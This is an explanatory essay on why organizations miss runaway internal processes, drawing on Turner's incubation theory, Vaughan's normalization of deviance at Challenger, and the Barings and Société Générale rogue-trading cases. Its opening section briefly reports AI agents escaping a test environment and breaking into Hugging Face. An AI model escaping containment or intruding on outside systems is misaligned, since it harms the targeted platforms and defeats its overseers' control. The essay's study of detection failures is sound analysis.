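# Why organizations miss runaway internal processes, from rogue trading to unnoticed system drift

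## What a runaway internal process is, and how organizations watch for one

A runaway internal process is activity inside an organization that keeps growing beyond what anyone authorized or intended, while the people responsible for it fail to stop it. The activity may be a series of trades, a stream of payments or a program running on a server. The definition excludes outside attacks and single sudden blunders. These cases are puzzling because they continue for a while, sometimes for years, in organizations that employ people to find them, and they often leave records that someone could have read at the time.

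In the oldest form, a person hides the activity, as at Barings, the London bank destroyed in 1995 by one trader's concealed losses. Some of the records are then false, because the person causing the trouble also shapes what colleagues see. Software can run away without any concealment. A program follows its code with nobody steering it, and the evidence sits in logs or error messages that no one has the job of reading. The newest form involves an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human direction. The agent pursues its task by means that nobody approved, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents usually leave a transcript, the stored record of their reasoning, actions and outputs, so evidence tends to be plentiful, but people may not read it in time.

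Some of these processes begin as drift, in which a system or practice departs from its intended behavior in steps too small to attract notice. *Drifting into failure* (2014), a safety research paper on how accidents build up, describes periods of "gradually increasing (but essentially unrecognised) risk" before the accident.

### The ordinary controls

A control is any check that prevents or reveals unauthorized or faulty activity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, lists common controls in its rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). They include authorizing transactions, recording them accurately and promptly, limiting who can handle money and records, and having managers compare actual results with planned ones. The 2025 edition sensibly emphasizes prevention, but once a process has run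 away, prevention has failed and the organization has to rely on detection.

In a hypothetical case, a small furniture maker employs a buyer who orders timber and also approves the merchants' invoices. Every month the firm pays for 100 planks and receives 80. The buyer may be careless, or may be sharing the overpayment with a merchant. Either way, nobody else is likely to find out, because only the buyer, who has a reason to keep quiet, sees both the order and the bill.

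The standard remedy is segregation of duties, the rule that whoever starts a transaction must not also record it or check it. The buyer still orders the timber, but a warehouse worker counts the planks, and a bookkeeper pays only after comparing the order, the count and the invoice. The bookkeeper's task is called reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same activity and explaining every difference. If the buyer fills in the delivery count, the records are not independent and can agree even when planks are missing. Reconciliation also fails if the bookkeeper notices that 20 planks are missing but accepts every month that they are "on the way", because the difference is never explained.

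Banks use the same arrangement on a larger scale. The trading desk buys and sells, and a separate settlement office, often called the back office, confirms each trade with the other party, moves the money and keeps the records. A trader who also runs settlement is like the buyer who approves the invoices. Banks also set position limits, which cap how much a trader may hold at once and therefore how much the bank can lose on a wrong bet. These limits work only if someone other than the trader measures the position accurately. Internal auditors are employees who periodically check whether all these controls work. Ideally they report to the board, not to the managers whose work they inspect.

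Any of these controls can produce an alert, a signal from a person or a machine that something may be wrong and needs checking. Alerts raised by harmless activity are called false alarms. The number of false alarms staff must check depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad. An alert must also reach someone with the authority to stop the activity, and passing it to that person is called escalation. At the furniture maker, for example, the bookkeeper can query an invoice, but only the owner can suspend the buyer.

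Controls cost money, and GAO lets managers decide how much control each risk deserves. It also warns that controls that worked before may fail when conditions change, and it asks managers to reassess the risks before they start a new program. The same advice applies to a bank entering a new market or a company giving software new powers.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave an early systematic answer to why organizations with controls like these still miss what is going on inside them. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he studied the public inquiries into three major disasters to find what had preceded them. He expanded the argument in a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*.

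Turner's sequence begins with an organization that holds settled beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During what he called the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Another event then exposes the accumulated problems, and disaster follows at once. The organization turns to rescue and later revises its beliefs. *Barry Turner*, a 2023 retrospective on his work, lists his reasons why the incubation period can last so long. People hold rigid assumptions, and a "decoy" problem distracts them from a bigger one that is growing. They also dismiss complaints from outsiders, lose information in complicated situations, let precautions fall out of date, and are reluctant to fear the worst.

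Chris Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who condensed Turner's account of how warning information fails into five possibilities. The information may be completely unknown. People may note it without appreciating its importance, hold the pieces without putting them together, or keep bad news from senior managers. The information may also fit none of the organization's categories.

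Turner also argued that one person's error rarely produces a disaster in a supposedly secure area unless it has time to develop and a large organization unwittingly puts resources behind it. A hierarchy built to carry out tasks efficiently will do the same with a mistaken task. This is directly relevant to rogue traders and autonomous software.

There are good reasons to be careful with Turner's theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), thought that a minority of accidents come from small failures interacting in ways nobody could have foreseen. Such accidents don't require a long history of misread warnings. Perrow also objected that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. This objection seems hard for either minor studies or major inquiries to escape, because a list of overlooked warnings at a failed firm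 doesn't show how many identical warnings proved harmless elsewhere. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. It is fairer to ask what information particular people had at the time and what they did with it.

### Vaughan and the O-ring reports

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, applied that test to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and the designers had expected hot gas to reach neither. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reporting in 1986, traced flight by flight what NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, did when gas reached the O-rings.

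After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in the problem-tracking system at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters. In February 1984, two joints on one flight came back damaged, and this time Thiokol filed a report. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring and noted that a ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inch missing. Marshall accepted this margin of about five percent and recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches.

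The damage then became common, partly because of a control, the preflight test of the seals. Technicians forced air into the joints, which blew holes in the protective putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through those holes. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with trouble in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent. Both organizations knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it made the test more reliable.

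In June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. The ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flying until someone solved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem in the tracking system although the repair was unfinished. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the constraint from coming up at the final review.

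In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls thinking the disaster "a typical case of misconduct" until she read the original documents in the National Archives. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a short account of her research, Vaughan (1997) concludes that it was a mistake. The engineers who objected on the eve of the launch had themselves recommended flying for years. She calls what happened the normalization of deviance, in which repeated breaches without harm come to look acceptable. In formal decisions, people analyzed evidence they had first seen as a sign of danger and reinterpreted it as acceptable. The first step, when they expected no damage but found some and accepted it, mattered most because every later decision could build on that precedent.

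The signals made this easier. Some were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by several clean ones. Others were weak. Severe damage was found after a January 1985 launch that followed three freezing nights, but the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to recur. By mid-1985 erosion had become routine, and the engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

Senior reviewers did not correct the pattern, which Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes to "structural secrecy", where information can be lost without anyone hiding it. The reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so the engineers' conclusion gained authority as it passed through each review. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests. The commission found that an 18-page briefing on the January 1985 damage, which named cold as a concern,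 had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature by the time it reached the top level.

Vaughan's account is persuasive for the years up to 1984 but less complete for the last year. She writes that NASA's managers followed every launch decision rule, but the Presidential Commission found that NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell the next level about the launch constraint, and that the higher levels apparently never learned of it. Also, not everyone had come to see the erosion as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that a failure in one of the joints between booster segments could mean "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October a colleague began his own report on its progress with the word "HELP!"

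### Four ways of missing a signal

To say that an organization "missed" something can therefore mean quite different things, and each calls for a different repair. The furniture maker could fail in any of these ways:

| What happened to the signal | At the furniture maker | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No signal existed | The buyer orders, counts and approves, so there is no second record | A separate count at the warehouse |
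| A signal existed and nobody read it | The warehouse counts the planks and files the slips in a drawer | A named person who has to compare slips with invoices |
| Someone read it and explained it away | The bookkeeper sees the shortfall and puts it down to late deliveries | Proof of each explanation, from someone other than the buyer |
| Someone understood it and did not act | The bookkeeper is sure, but the buyer is the owner's brother | A route to someone able and willing to stop the payments |

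More alerts help mainly in the first situation and can make the second worse. The last two are the hardest to tell apart because the difference depends on what people believed, and after a disaster people find it more comfortable to say they were mistaken than to admit they knew. Memos from the time are better evidence of what they believed than later testimony.

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers missed the link between cold and O-ring damage, although the files contained the data that showed it. They looked only at the flights with damage, and among those, temperature seemed to make no difference. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, compared with three incidents in twenty warmer flights.

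People can also miss the same thing in different ways at the same time. In January 1986 Boisjoly understood the danger of the joint, but the booster project had spent years explaining away the erosion. The Presidential Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

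## Barings, 1992 to 1995: reported profits that nobody checked

Barings, founded in 1762, was Britain's oldest merchant bank, and its clients included the Queen. On February 26, 1995, it went into administration, a British form of bankruptcy protection, because Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, had lost more money than the bank had. Two official inquiries reconstructed the events. The Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) in July. The board was part of the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings. In October, two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, published a second report for Singapore's finance ministry.

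### One man in both offices

In 1992 Barings sent Leeson, a clerk in its London office, to run settlement at the new subsidiary, which traded on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange. According to *Derivatives Debacles* (Kuprianov, 1995), a case study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Leeson soon asked to take the exchange's trading exams and passed them. By mid-1993 he was also general manager and head trader, and he still ran settlement.

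Letting Leeson run both trading and the back office was less strange at first than it looks now. Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling*, a finance paper on Leeson's trading, explains that Barings saw no need to separate the two jobs because the Singapore office would only carry out orders for clients of other Barings companies. Those clients would know what they had ordered, so there would be a second record outside the office. A British judge later accepted that small Singapore brokers often combined the two jobs and that doing so added little risk in 1992 and 1993, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of the case. But by early 1993 Leeson was also trading with Barings' own money. Those trades had no client to notice a mistake, so the only check was the back office, which he ran.

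Barings had authorized Leeson to make one kind of trade on its own account, called arbitrage. He was to trade futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The contracts were mostly on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices, and on Japanese government bonds. Nearly identical contracts traded in Singapore and in Japan, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one at the same time and keep the difference. This carries little risk because whatever one contract loses the other gains. In fact he bet on which way prices would move. He also sold options, which he had no authority to do.

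Leeson put the losses in account 88888, which he opened on July 3, 1992, two days after the subsidiary began trading. It was nominally an error account, where brokers put small trading mistakes until they clear them, normally the same day. Within about a week he had staff leave it out of the activity reports that went to London. After that he used his control of the records to book losses in the hidden account and profits in the accounts London could see.

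He lost £2 million in 1992. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, sets out the British inquiry's figures for the later years:

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million loss | £827 million |

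Leeson's losses stood at £827 million on February 27, 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to about £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the British report. That paper puts the group's capital at about £350 million, while Kuprianov gives shareholders' equity as £440 million. The final loss was more than twice either amount.

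At the end of 1994 Barings might still have survived. By then Leeson had sold tens of thousands of options that would make money as long as the Nikkei stayed roughly where it was. On January 17 an earthquake struck Kobe. The index fell by more than 1,500 points over the next five days, and the options lost £68 million. Leeson responded by buying enormous quantities of Nikkei futures. By February 6 the market had recovered enough to bring his total loss back to £253 million, but then it fell again and he kept buying, with a quarter of the eventual loss coming on a single day.

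### How doubling produces a good record

Leeson wrote in his memoir of "doubling up and doubling up" to win back his losses. The arithmetic of doubling helps explain how such a process can look healthy for so long. The example here is stylized and does not reconstruct his trades.

A gambler bets one unit on the toss of a fair coin. If he wins, he stops. If he loses, he doubles the stake and bets again, up to ten bets in all. Suppose he loses three times and wins the fourth. He has lost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and won 8, so he finishes one unit ahead. The same is true whichever bet he wins. The probability that he loses all ten is 1 in 1,024, and he then loses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units. He gains one unit in the other 1,023 of 1,024 sequences, so his average result is zero.

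If he plays one sequence on each of 250 working days, his chance of getting through the year without a failure is (1,023/1,024)²⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. Most people who gambled like this would therefore win on all 250 days of their first year, and an employer who looked only at the results would think them brilliant.

The gambler's stakes are much more informative than his results. On a bad day he must stake 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units, and anyone watching the cash drawer would notice the doubling well before the tenth loss. The last bet accounts for about half of the final loss. A firm limit of 16 units per bet would stop him after five losses, when he was down only 31 units.

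Brown and Steenbeek looked for this pattern in the exchanges' daily data and in the record of Leeson's last weeks. They found that he greatly expanded his position when prices fell and sold some of it when they rose, and concluded that he was following a doubling strategy. Until October 1993 he always recovered his losses. By his own account, a rising market in July that year turned a £6 million loss back into a profit.

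Unlike the gambler's wins, Leeson's reported profits were fictitious from the start. Doubling explains why the hidden loss stayed small for more than a year and then grew very quickly, but London saw a good record throughout because Leeson was writing it himself.

### The warnings and what became of them

The size of the reported profits was itself a warning, because any firm that can trade on both exchanges can do this kind of arbitrage, and competition should keep the gains small. Yet Barings' managers acknowledged at one point that Leeson's arbitrage brought in over 60 percent of the revenue of their worldwide derivatives business. Their explanation was that Barings belonged to both exchanges and had found a niche. The chairman, Peter Baring, concluded that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business". He and his colleagues assumed that most of the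 reported profit came from Nikkei contracts, but Leeson's reports for 1994 showed about five times as much from government bonds. One executive remarked, "This guy must be busting his intraday limits or something", but nobody seriously challenged the reports until it was too late.

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all of these duties. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. No senior manager in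 London checked whether anyone had carried out the main recommendations.

Meanwhile London's own books did not balance. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995), citing confidential documents prepared for the bank's administrators, put the unreconciled amount at £22 million at the end of 1993 and £306 million on February 24, 1995. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, was worried about the gap and went to Singapore in October 1994 to question Leeson, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November Hawes suggested that another visit "was probably required", but it did not take place. The same month a memo to the chief executive called the bank's systems and control culture "distinctly flaky", according to the British report, quoted in Human Factors 101's article *Barings Bank*. In January Hawes pressed again for a visit. Another executive whom London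 had hoped to post to Singapore declined to move. Hawes finally went on February 6.

By then an outsider had named the hidden account. *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster* (Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that on January 5 the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the payments on account 88888. Six days later a senior exchange official, Soo Yu Chuan, wrote to Jones, the manager who had given the auditors their promise. Soo complained that with Leeson away, Barings could not explain the shortfall, and that Barings appeared to be financing the account's positions itself. That would break the exchange's rules if the account belonged to a customer, as its label at the exchange indicated. The letter arrived more than six weeks before the collapse and should have exposed Leeson, because anyone who asked which customer owned the account would have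 found that there was none.

When the Singapore exchange also asked Barings' London office whether the bank could meet its obligations, the office assured the exchange that it could. The exchange was also too trusting. It had apparently relaxed its limits on Leeson's positions because he claimed to hold opposite ones in Osaka, when in fact he was betting on a rise in both places. The Osaka exchange regularly published a list of its most active traders' positions, but officials in Singapore seem never to have looked at it.

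The outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found a separate problem in January, a sum of about $75 million that an American investment firm supposedly owed to the subsidiary. Leeson explained it with an invented story and forged documents. On February 6 Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, told the head of derivatives trading that the problem was an "operational error". The risk committee heard the same explanation two days later, and on February 13 the head of group risk control repeated it to the management committee. As with the O-rings at NASA, the explanation went up through the organization without anyone at the higher levels testing it.

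On January 27 the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, asked Barings executives about rumors that the firm had suffered losses in Osaka and could not pay. The news service Bloomberg called the same day about the firm's large positions there. Managers who believed Leeson's claim that he held matching positions in Singapore could answer both inquiries by citing it.

### The money that London sent

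Leeson could alter most of Barings' records of his trading, but not the exchange's demands for cash. A futures exchange requires a deposit, called margin, on every position. It revalues the positions at the end of each trading day, and whoever has lost money must pay in more. A firm therefore has to find the cash to cover a loss even if the loss is missing from its accounts. Cash flow is a useful signal because it is largely independent of the trader. The amount depends on market prices, and an outside party collects it.

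The demands for cash were an imperfect signal. Leeson found ways to hold them down for a time, and at first he could meet them from surplus customer deposits and the money he received for selling options. By early 1994 these sources no longer covered his losses. He began asking London for dollars that he did not link to any particular customer, and London sent them.

By the end London had sent £742 million. Kuprianov reports that £521 million of this went out after December 31, 1994, so about £221 million had gone before then, close to the hidden loss of £208 million at that date. The match is partly luck, since genuine trades also needed deposits and the options had paid for some of the losses. Still, London's payment records gave a rough measure of a loss that appeared nowhere in its accounts.

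Leeson said he needed the money because arbitrage earns little on each trade, so the volumes had to be large, and both exchanges required deposits. He also claimed that the Singapore exchange demanded payments during the day, before clients in other time zones could send their share. These reasons were not absurd, and the size of the transfers alone would not have proved anything. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that the authorized business did involve very large positions, spread over two countries and four subsidiaries, and that this served as camouflage.

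But managers in London could have asked whom the money was for. If it was for clients, they owed it back. Kenneth Clarke, the chancellor of the exchequer, presented the British findings to Parliament on July 18 (Hansard, 1995). He said the managers generally believed they were lending to clients, yet they had apparently lent more than £300 million while holding only about £31 million of collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. If the money was for Barings' own arbitrage, losses in Singapore should have produced similar gains in Japan. The bank would have had to keep deposits at both exchanges, but it would not have had to keep adding money unless the trading kept growing. Managers could have tested the first explanation by asking for a list of clients and the second by checking the balances in Japan.

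London paid without an independent check and without matching the requests to any known position. Clarke told Parliament that anyone who had examined the supporting information should have found it meaningless. The board wrote that the failure to investigate the transfers "played a major part in the collapse" (quoted in Eisenhammer, 1995, *Barings casualties face fines and City blackballing*).

Details of the hidden account were reaching London. Leeson had removed the account from the activity reports, but it remained in the file that listed margin. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, a 1995 news article, notes Lim and Tan's finding that the group's securities company received daily details of the margin calls on all of the Singapore trades. Nobody read them. Société Générale would later have a similar signal in its cash-flow data.

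A limit on Barings' transfers to its Singapore operation might have forced somebody to examine them. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before putting more than 25 percent of their capital at risk in one place. In 1993 a Bank of England official informally exempted Barings from this rule for its dealings with the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. The official also let Barings treat its bank and its securities company as one, which removed the limit on lending between them. The Bank of England took almost two years to reimpose the 25 percent limit. The Board of Banking Supervision called the exemption an error of judgment but could not determine whether the delay in ending it had contributed to the collapse.

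When someone finally tried to reconcile the Singapore accounts, the discrepancy emerged quickly. Hawes had brought Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, from London. Railton found that the books did not balance and that one account was out by $190 million. He spent more than a week trying to get Leeson to meet him. On the evening of February 23, Leeson came to a meeting, heard the first difficult questions, excused himself and left the country. His colleagues found the hidden account within hours.

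### Neglect or willful blindness

The two inquiries disagreed about what this showed about the managers. The British board blamed concealed trading, apparently by one person, and a failure of controls "of the most basic kind". It found that no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities between October 1993 and the start of 1995. Barings had a matrix structure, in which staff report to more than one boss, and several managers told the inquiry they had been confused about who was responsible for Singapore.

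Lim and Tan were harsher, writing that managers could have stayed ignorant of the account only if they "had persistently shut themselves from the truth". The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* quotes this and describes the inspectors' most serious accusation, that Norris and James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, had played down the $75 million discrepancy and discouraged an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them.

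Neither inquiry had everything it needed. Leeson refused to cooperate with the British board, and legal obstacles kept it from seeing some of the Singapore documents, so it could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone. The Singapore inspectors complained that the Bank of England had obstructed them. Their report did not discuss the role of Singapore's central bank.

The response to the 1994 warnings fits the British explanation well. The auditors and the treasurer raised real concerns and managers more or less agreed with them, but the promised changes and visits did not happen, which looks like neglect. The managers' inaction in January 1995 is harder to excuse. The exchange had named the account in writing, and the auditors had found $75 million missing from a business that supposedly took no risk. Either fact justified sending someone to Singapore that week with the authority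 to inspect the books. Managers had to make some effort to stay ignorant after that, so the inspectors' phrase seems fair here.

Most senior managers probably did not know about the losses. In eight weeks they sent Singapore more than the bank's entire capital, and if they had understood where it was going, they would have been knowingly wrecking their own firm. Brown and Steenbeek mention a suggestion by two other economists that managers may have known and let Leeson keep gambling because nothing else could save the bank. That is possible, but when Hawes assured the exchange in February that Barings knew about the positions and would meet its obligations, he believed that opposite positions in Osaka hedged them. Meanwhile, the clerk he had brought with him was trying to get answers from Leeson. Even if the alleged cover-up happened, it concerned a discrepancy that the auditors found in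 January 1995, so it cannot explain why London had been sending money without asking questions for most of the previous year.

The Singapore subsidiary later sued Deloitte & Touche, its auditors for 1992 and 1993, and the judge found them negligent. For example, the 1993 balance sheet showed that the exchange owed the subsidiary more than the subsidiary held for its customers, a sign that the subsidiary was trading for itself. The judge reduced the damages by 50 to 80 percent, depending on the period, because the subsidiary was also at fault. In law, its fault included Leeson's fraud as well as the managers' neglect. The judge found that by the end of April 1994, ten months before Barings collapsed, London had been sending the unexplained dollars for so long that it should have investigated them itself, so the auditors owed nothing for later losses.

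## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008: seventy-five alerts answered one at a time

Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, separated trading from the processing of trades, which Barings had not done in Singapore. When Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at its headquarters outside Paris, recorded a trade, people in other departments processed it, entered it in the accounts and measured its risk. They noticed problems with his trades dozens of times, usually asked him about them, and accepted his answers. In January 2008 his hidden positions cost the bank €4.9 billion.

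The most detailed account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors. A Special Committee of three independent directors oversaw their work and hired the accounting firm PwC to assess the bank's controls. PwC (2008) did not repeat the inspectors' investigation of the fraud, so both reports rely largely on the bank's own account.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

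Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 in the middle office, which processes traders' records and passes them to the back office, and became a trader in 2005. The judgment of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010), the court that tried him, describes his duties as a trader. He sold clients turbo warrants, options that become worthless once a share price or an index crosses a set barrier, and bought shares or futures to offset the risk. In 2007 he also began trading competitors' warrants for the bank's own profit. In both kinds of trading, he was supposed to leave the bank with little exposure to the direction of the market.

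He bet on that direction anyway, and he entered fictitious trades the other way so that the bank's systems showed almost no risk. The inspectors reconstructed the size of his hidden positions:

| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million, in shares of the insurer Allianz |
| August 2006 | About €140 million, in shares |
| January 24, 2007 | €850 million, betting on a fall in the DAX, the German share index |
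| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion |
| July 19, 2007 | More than €30 billion |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion, after he had closed the first position and built another |
| December 31, 2007 | Close to zero, with a hidden gain of €1.5 billion |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise |

These figures are the face value of the contracts, so a €49 billion bet on a rising market loses €490 million if the market falls by one percent.

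The steep growth began as Kerviel's manager was leaving. The manager resigned on January 11, 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading book. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and got little help from his own superior.

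Unlike Leeson, who had hidden losses, Kerviel was hiding a profit at the end of 2007. In July his position had shown a loss of about €2.2 billion. Then the American mortgage crisis pushed share prices down, and by the end of the year he was €1.5 billion ahead. He couldn't report a gain of that size without revealing the bets behind it, so he entered fictitious trades that appeared to lose almost as much.

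Even the profit he reported was suspicious. He declared €43 million for 2007, six times his figure for 2006 and 59 percent of his desk's earnings. He attributed €25 million of it to trading for the bank's own account. When the inspectors reconstructed his authorized trades of this kind one by one, they could account for only about €3 million. None of his managers had asked for such an analysis.

From January 2007, the desk's risk limit was €125 million. The limit applied to the net position, which is what remained after opposite trades cancelled out, and Kerviel's fictitious trades brought the net position close to zero. The bank set no limit on the total size of the trades. On October 24, 2007, the risk department queried a €10 million breach of the limit, caused by shares Kerviel had kept overnight, and he replied to the email himself. A week later, his hidden futures position stood at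 €30 billion.

### What the alerts were and how staff closed them

The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange in which a control department raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Their final report lists 74, from June 2006 to January 2008. The interim version, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), lists 75. In the final report, 39 alerts were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and the inspectors could establish no link for the other ten.

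| What staff were checking | Department | Alerts | How they dealt with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk | Risk | 25 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, notified Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Traders' results against the accounts | Operations and finance | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Trades stuck between the traders' system and the back office's | Operations | 10 | Did not verify his answers or tell their own managers |
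| Large changes in account balances | Finance | 7 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | Operations | 6 | Did not verify his answers or tell their own managers |
| Trades between companies in the group | Finance | 5 | Accepted that he had named the wrong counterparty, meaning the other party to the trade |
| Other checks | Several | 8 | Mostly accepted an explanation or a cancellation, but one of these alerts exposed the fraud |

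One of the longest exchanges began in April 2007, when the monthly comparison of traders' results with the accounts showed a gap of €95 million. Most of it came from futures that had not reached the back office. Kerviel said he had entered them to correct a valuation error on some expired warrants, and as proof he gave staff a description of the warrants in Finnish. Some of the numbers in it matched his story, and staff had no time to verify the rest.

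The next month's comparison turned up two more futures, worth €142.8 million in profit. Kerviel blamed recording errors on two other warrants. His correction was about €14 million too large, so he supplied two more trades to remove the excess and forged emails to support them. This time someone raised the alert at the accounts committee, and the middle office told the managers two and three levels above Kerviel that his explanations were not coherent. Société Générale's inspectors found no reaction from either manager. Kerviel later told the police that one of them had asked him to sort out the discrepancies.

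The books of ClickOptions, a subsidiary, also did not match Kerviel's. A member of the finance staff found a difference of €7 million in April 2007, one of €242 million in May, two of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June, and another of €0.8 billion in July. Each time, the employee asked the operations department for an explanation, as the procedure required. Kerviel told operations that he had entered the wrong counterparty and that the trades were with outside banks. He forwarded forged emails from two of these banks and promised a correction that he never made. Finance accepted that there had been an error and did not tell a superior.

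A recording error is a poor explanation for four months of wrong numbers involving the same subsidiary, the largest over 100 times the first, though it could reasonably explain a single wrong number. The employee had all four numbers but considered each one separately.

In November 2007 Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters about his activity. One mentioned that he had bought 6,000 contracts in two hours. They were worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times the risk limit for his entire desk. The compliance department collected his explanations and sent them to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did not react. Compliance offered Eurex a conference call in December, and Eurex did not respond. The letters were less clear than the one the Singapore exchange had sent to Barings. Eurex had not asked about the size of the trades and was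 wrong about the direction of his positions, so Kerviel could truthfully contradict it.

### Following the procedure

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow the procedures. But staff seldom looked further than the procedures required, and they did not think to report even very large anomalies to a superior unless the procedures required it. PwC concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true. Kerviel made this confusion easy by quickly cancelling or changing any trade that someone asked about, which removed the discrepancy and so completed the employee's task.

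In Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the Special Committee also criticized the bank for splitting its controls among many units with no system for bringing their reports together. That explains only part of the failure, because some employees saw much of the pattern. In the inspectors' list, one employee raised seven of the ten alerts about stuck trades, and another raised six of the seven about account balances.

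The staff were also overloaded, because the desk's trading volume doubled in a year and the middle office was understaffed throughout 2007. PwC added that the support departments lacked senior staff, concentrated on getting trades executed properly, and gave little thought to fraud.

Perrow's objection to accident investigations partly applies here, since the inspectors' report does not show how many similar emails other traders received. The inspectors did search the rest of the bank's trading business for the same techniques and warning signs. They examined 315 employees more closely and concluded that none had used Kerviel's methods. So most such alerts were probably false alarms, which makes the staff's routine responses more understandable. But an unexplained difference of more than €1 billion deserved a manager's attention, no matter how many smaller ones were harmless.

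### The traces in the cash

As at Barings, futures trading required deposits and daily payments that Kerviel could not fake. From April 2007 his main trading book accounted on average for a quarter of the deposits that the equity derivatives division owed through the group's brokerage subsidiary in Frankfurt. In early November its share reached 60 percent. The broker's daily statement showed the amount for each account, including one that belonged only to Kerviel's book. The employees who received the statement had to find enough securities to cover the total, and they did not know whose account it was. A monthly breakdown of the costs identified his book, but it went only to an executive five levels above him.

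The daily payments were a weaker signal than at Barings, where London sent money to a single office. Société Générale made one pooled payment for all its traders, and the inspectors found no clear connection between the totals paid before mid-January 2008 and Kerviel's positions.

His manager also received a cash forecast for each trading book every morning. In June and July 2007, Kerviel's main book needed about €1 billion on average, while a book used for similar warrants in Germany needed €110 million on average over the year. Other books in the same department had even larger balances for legitimate reasons, so the manager would have needed to compare each balance with what the trader was authorized to do. The inspectors concluded that a detailed analysis might have revealed the fraud. PwC found that the bank's control procedures did not explicitly mention monitoring cash.

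One message should have been enough to reveal a problem without much analysis. On July 31, 2007, the division's treasurer told the head of Delta One, the manager two levels above Kerviel, about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's book. The manager asked Kerviel only whether he needed to renew them. Kerviel said he no longer needed the money because a client had repaid a product, and the manager did not pursue the matter.

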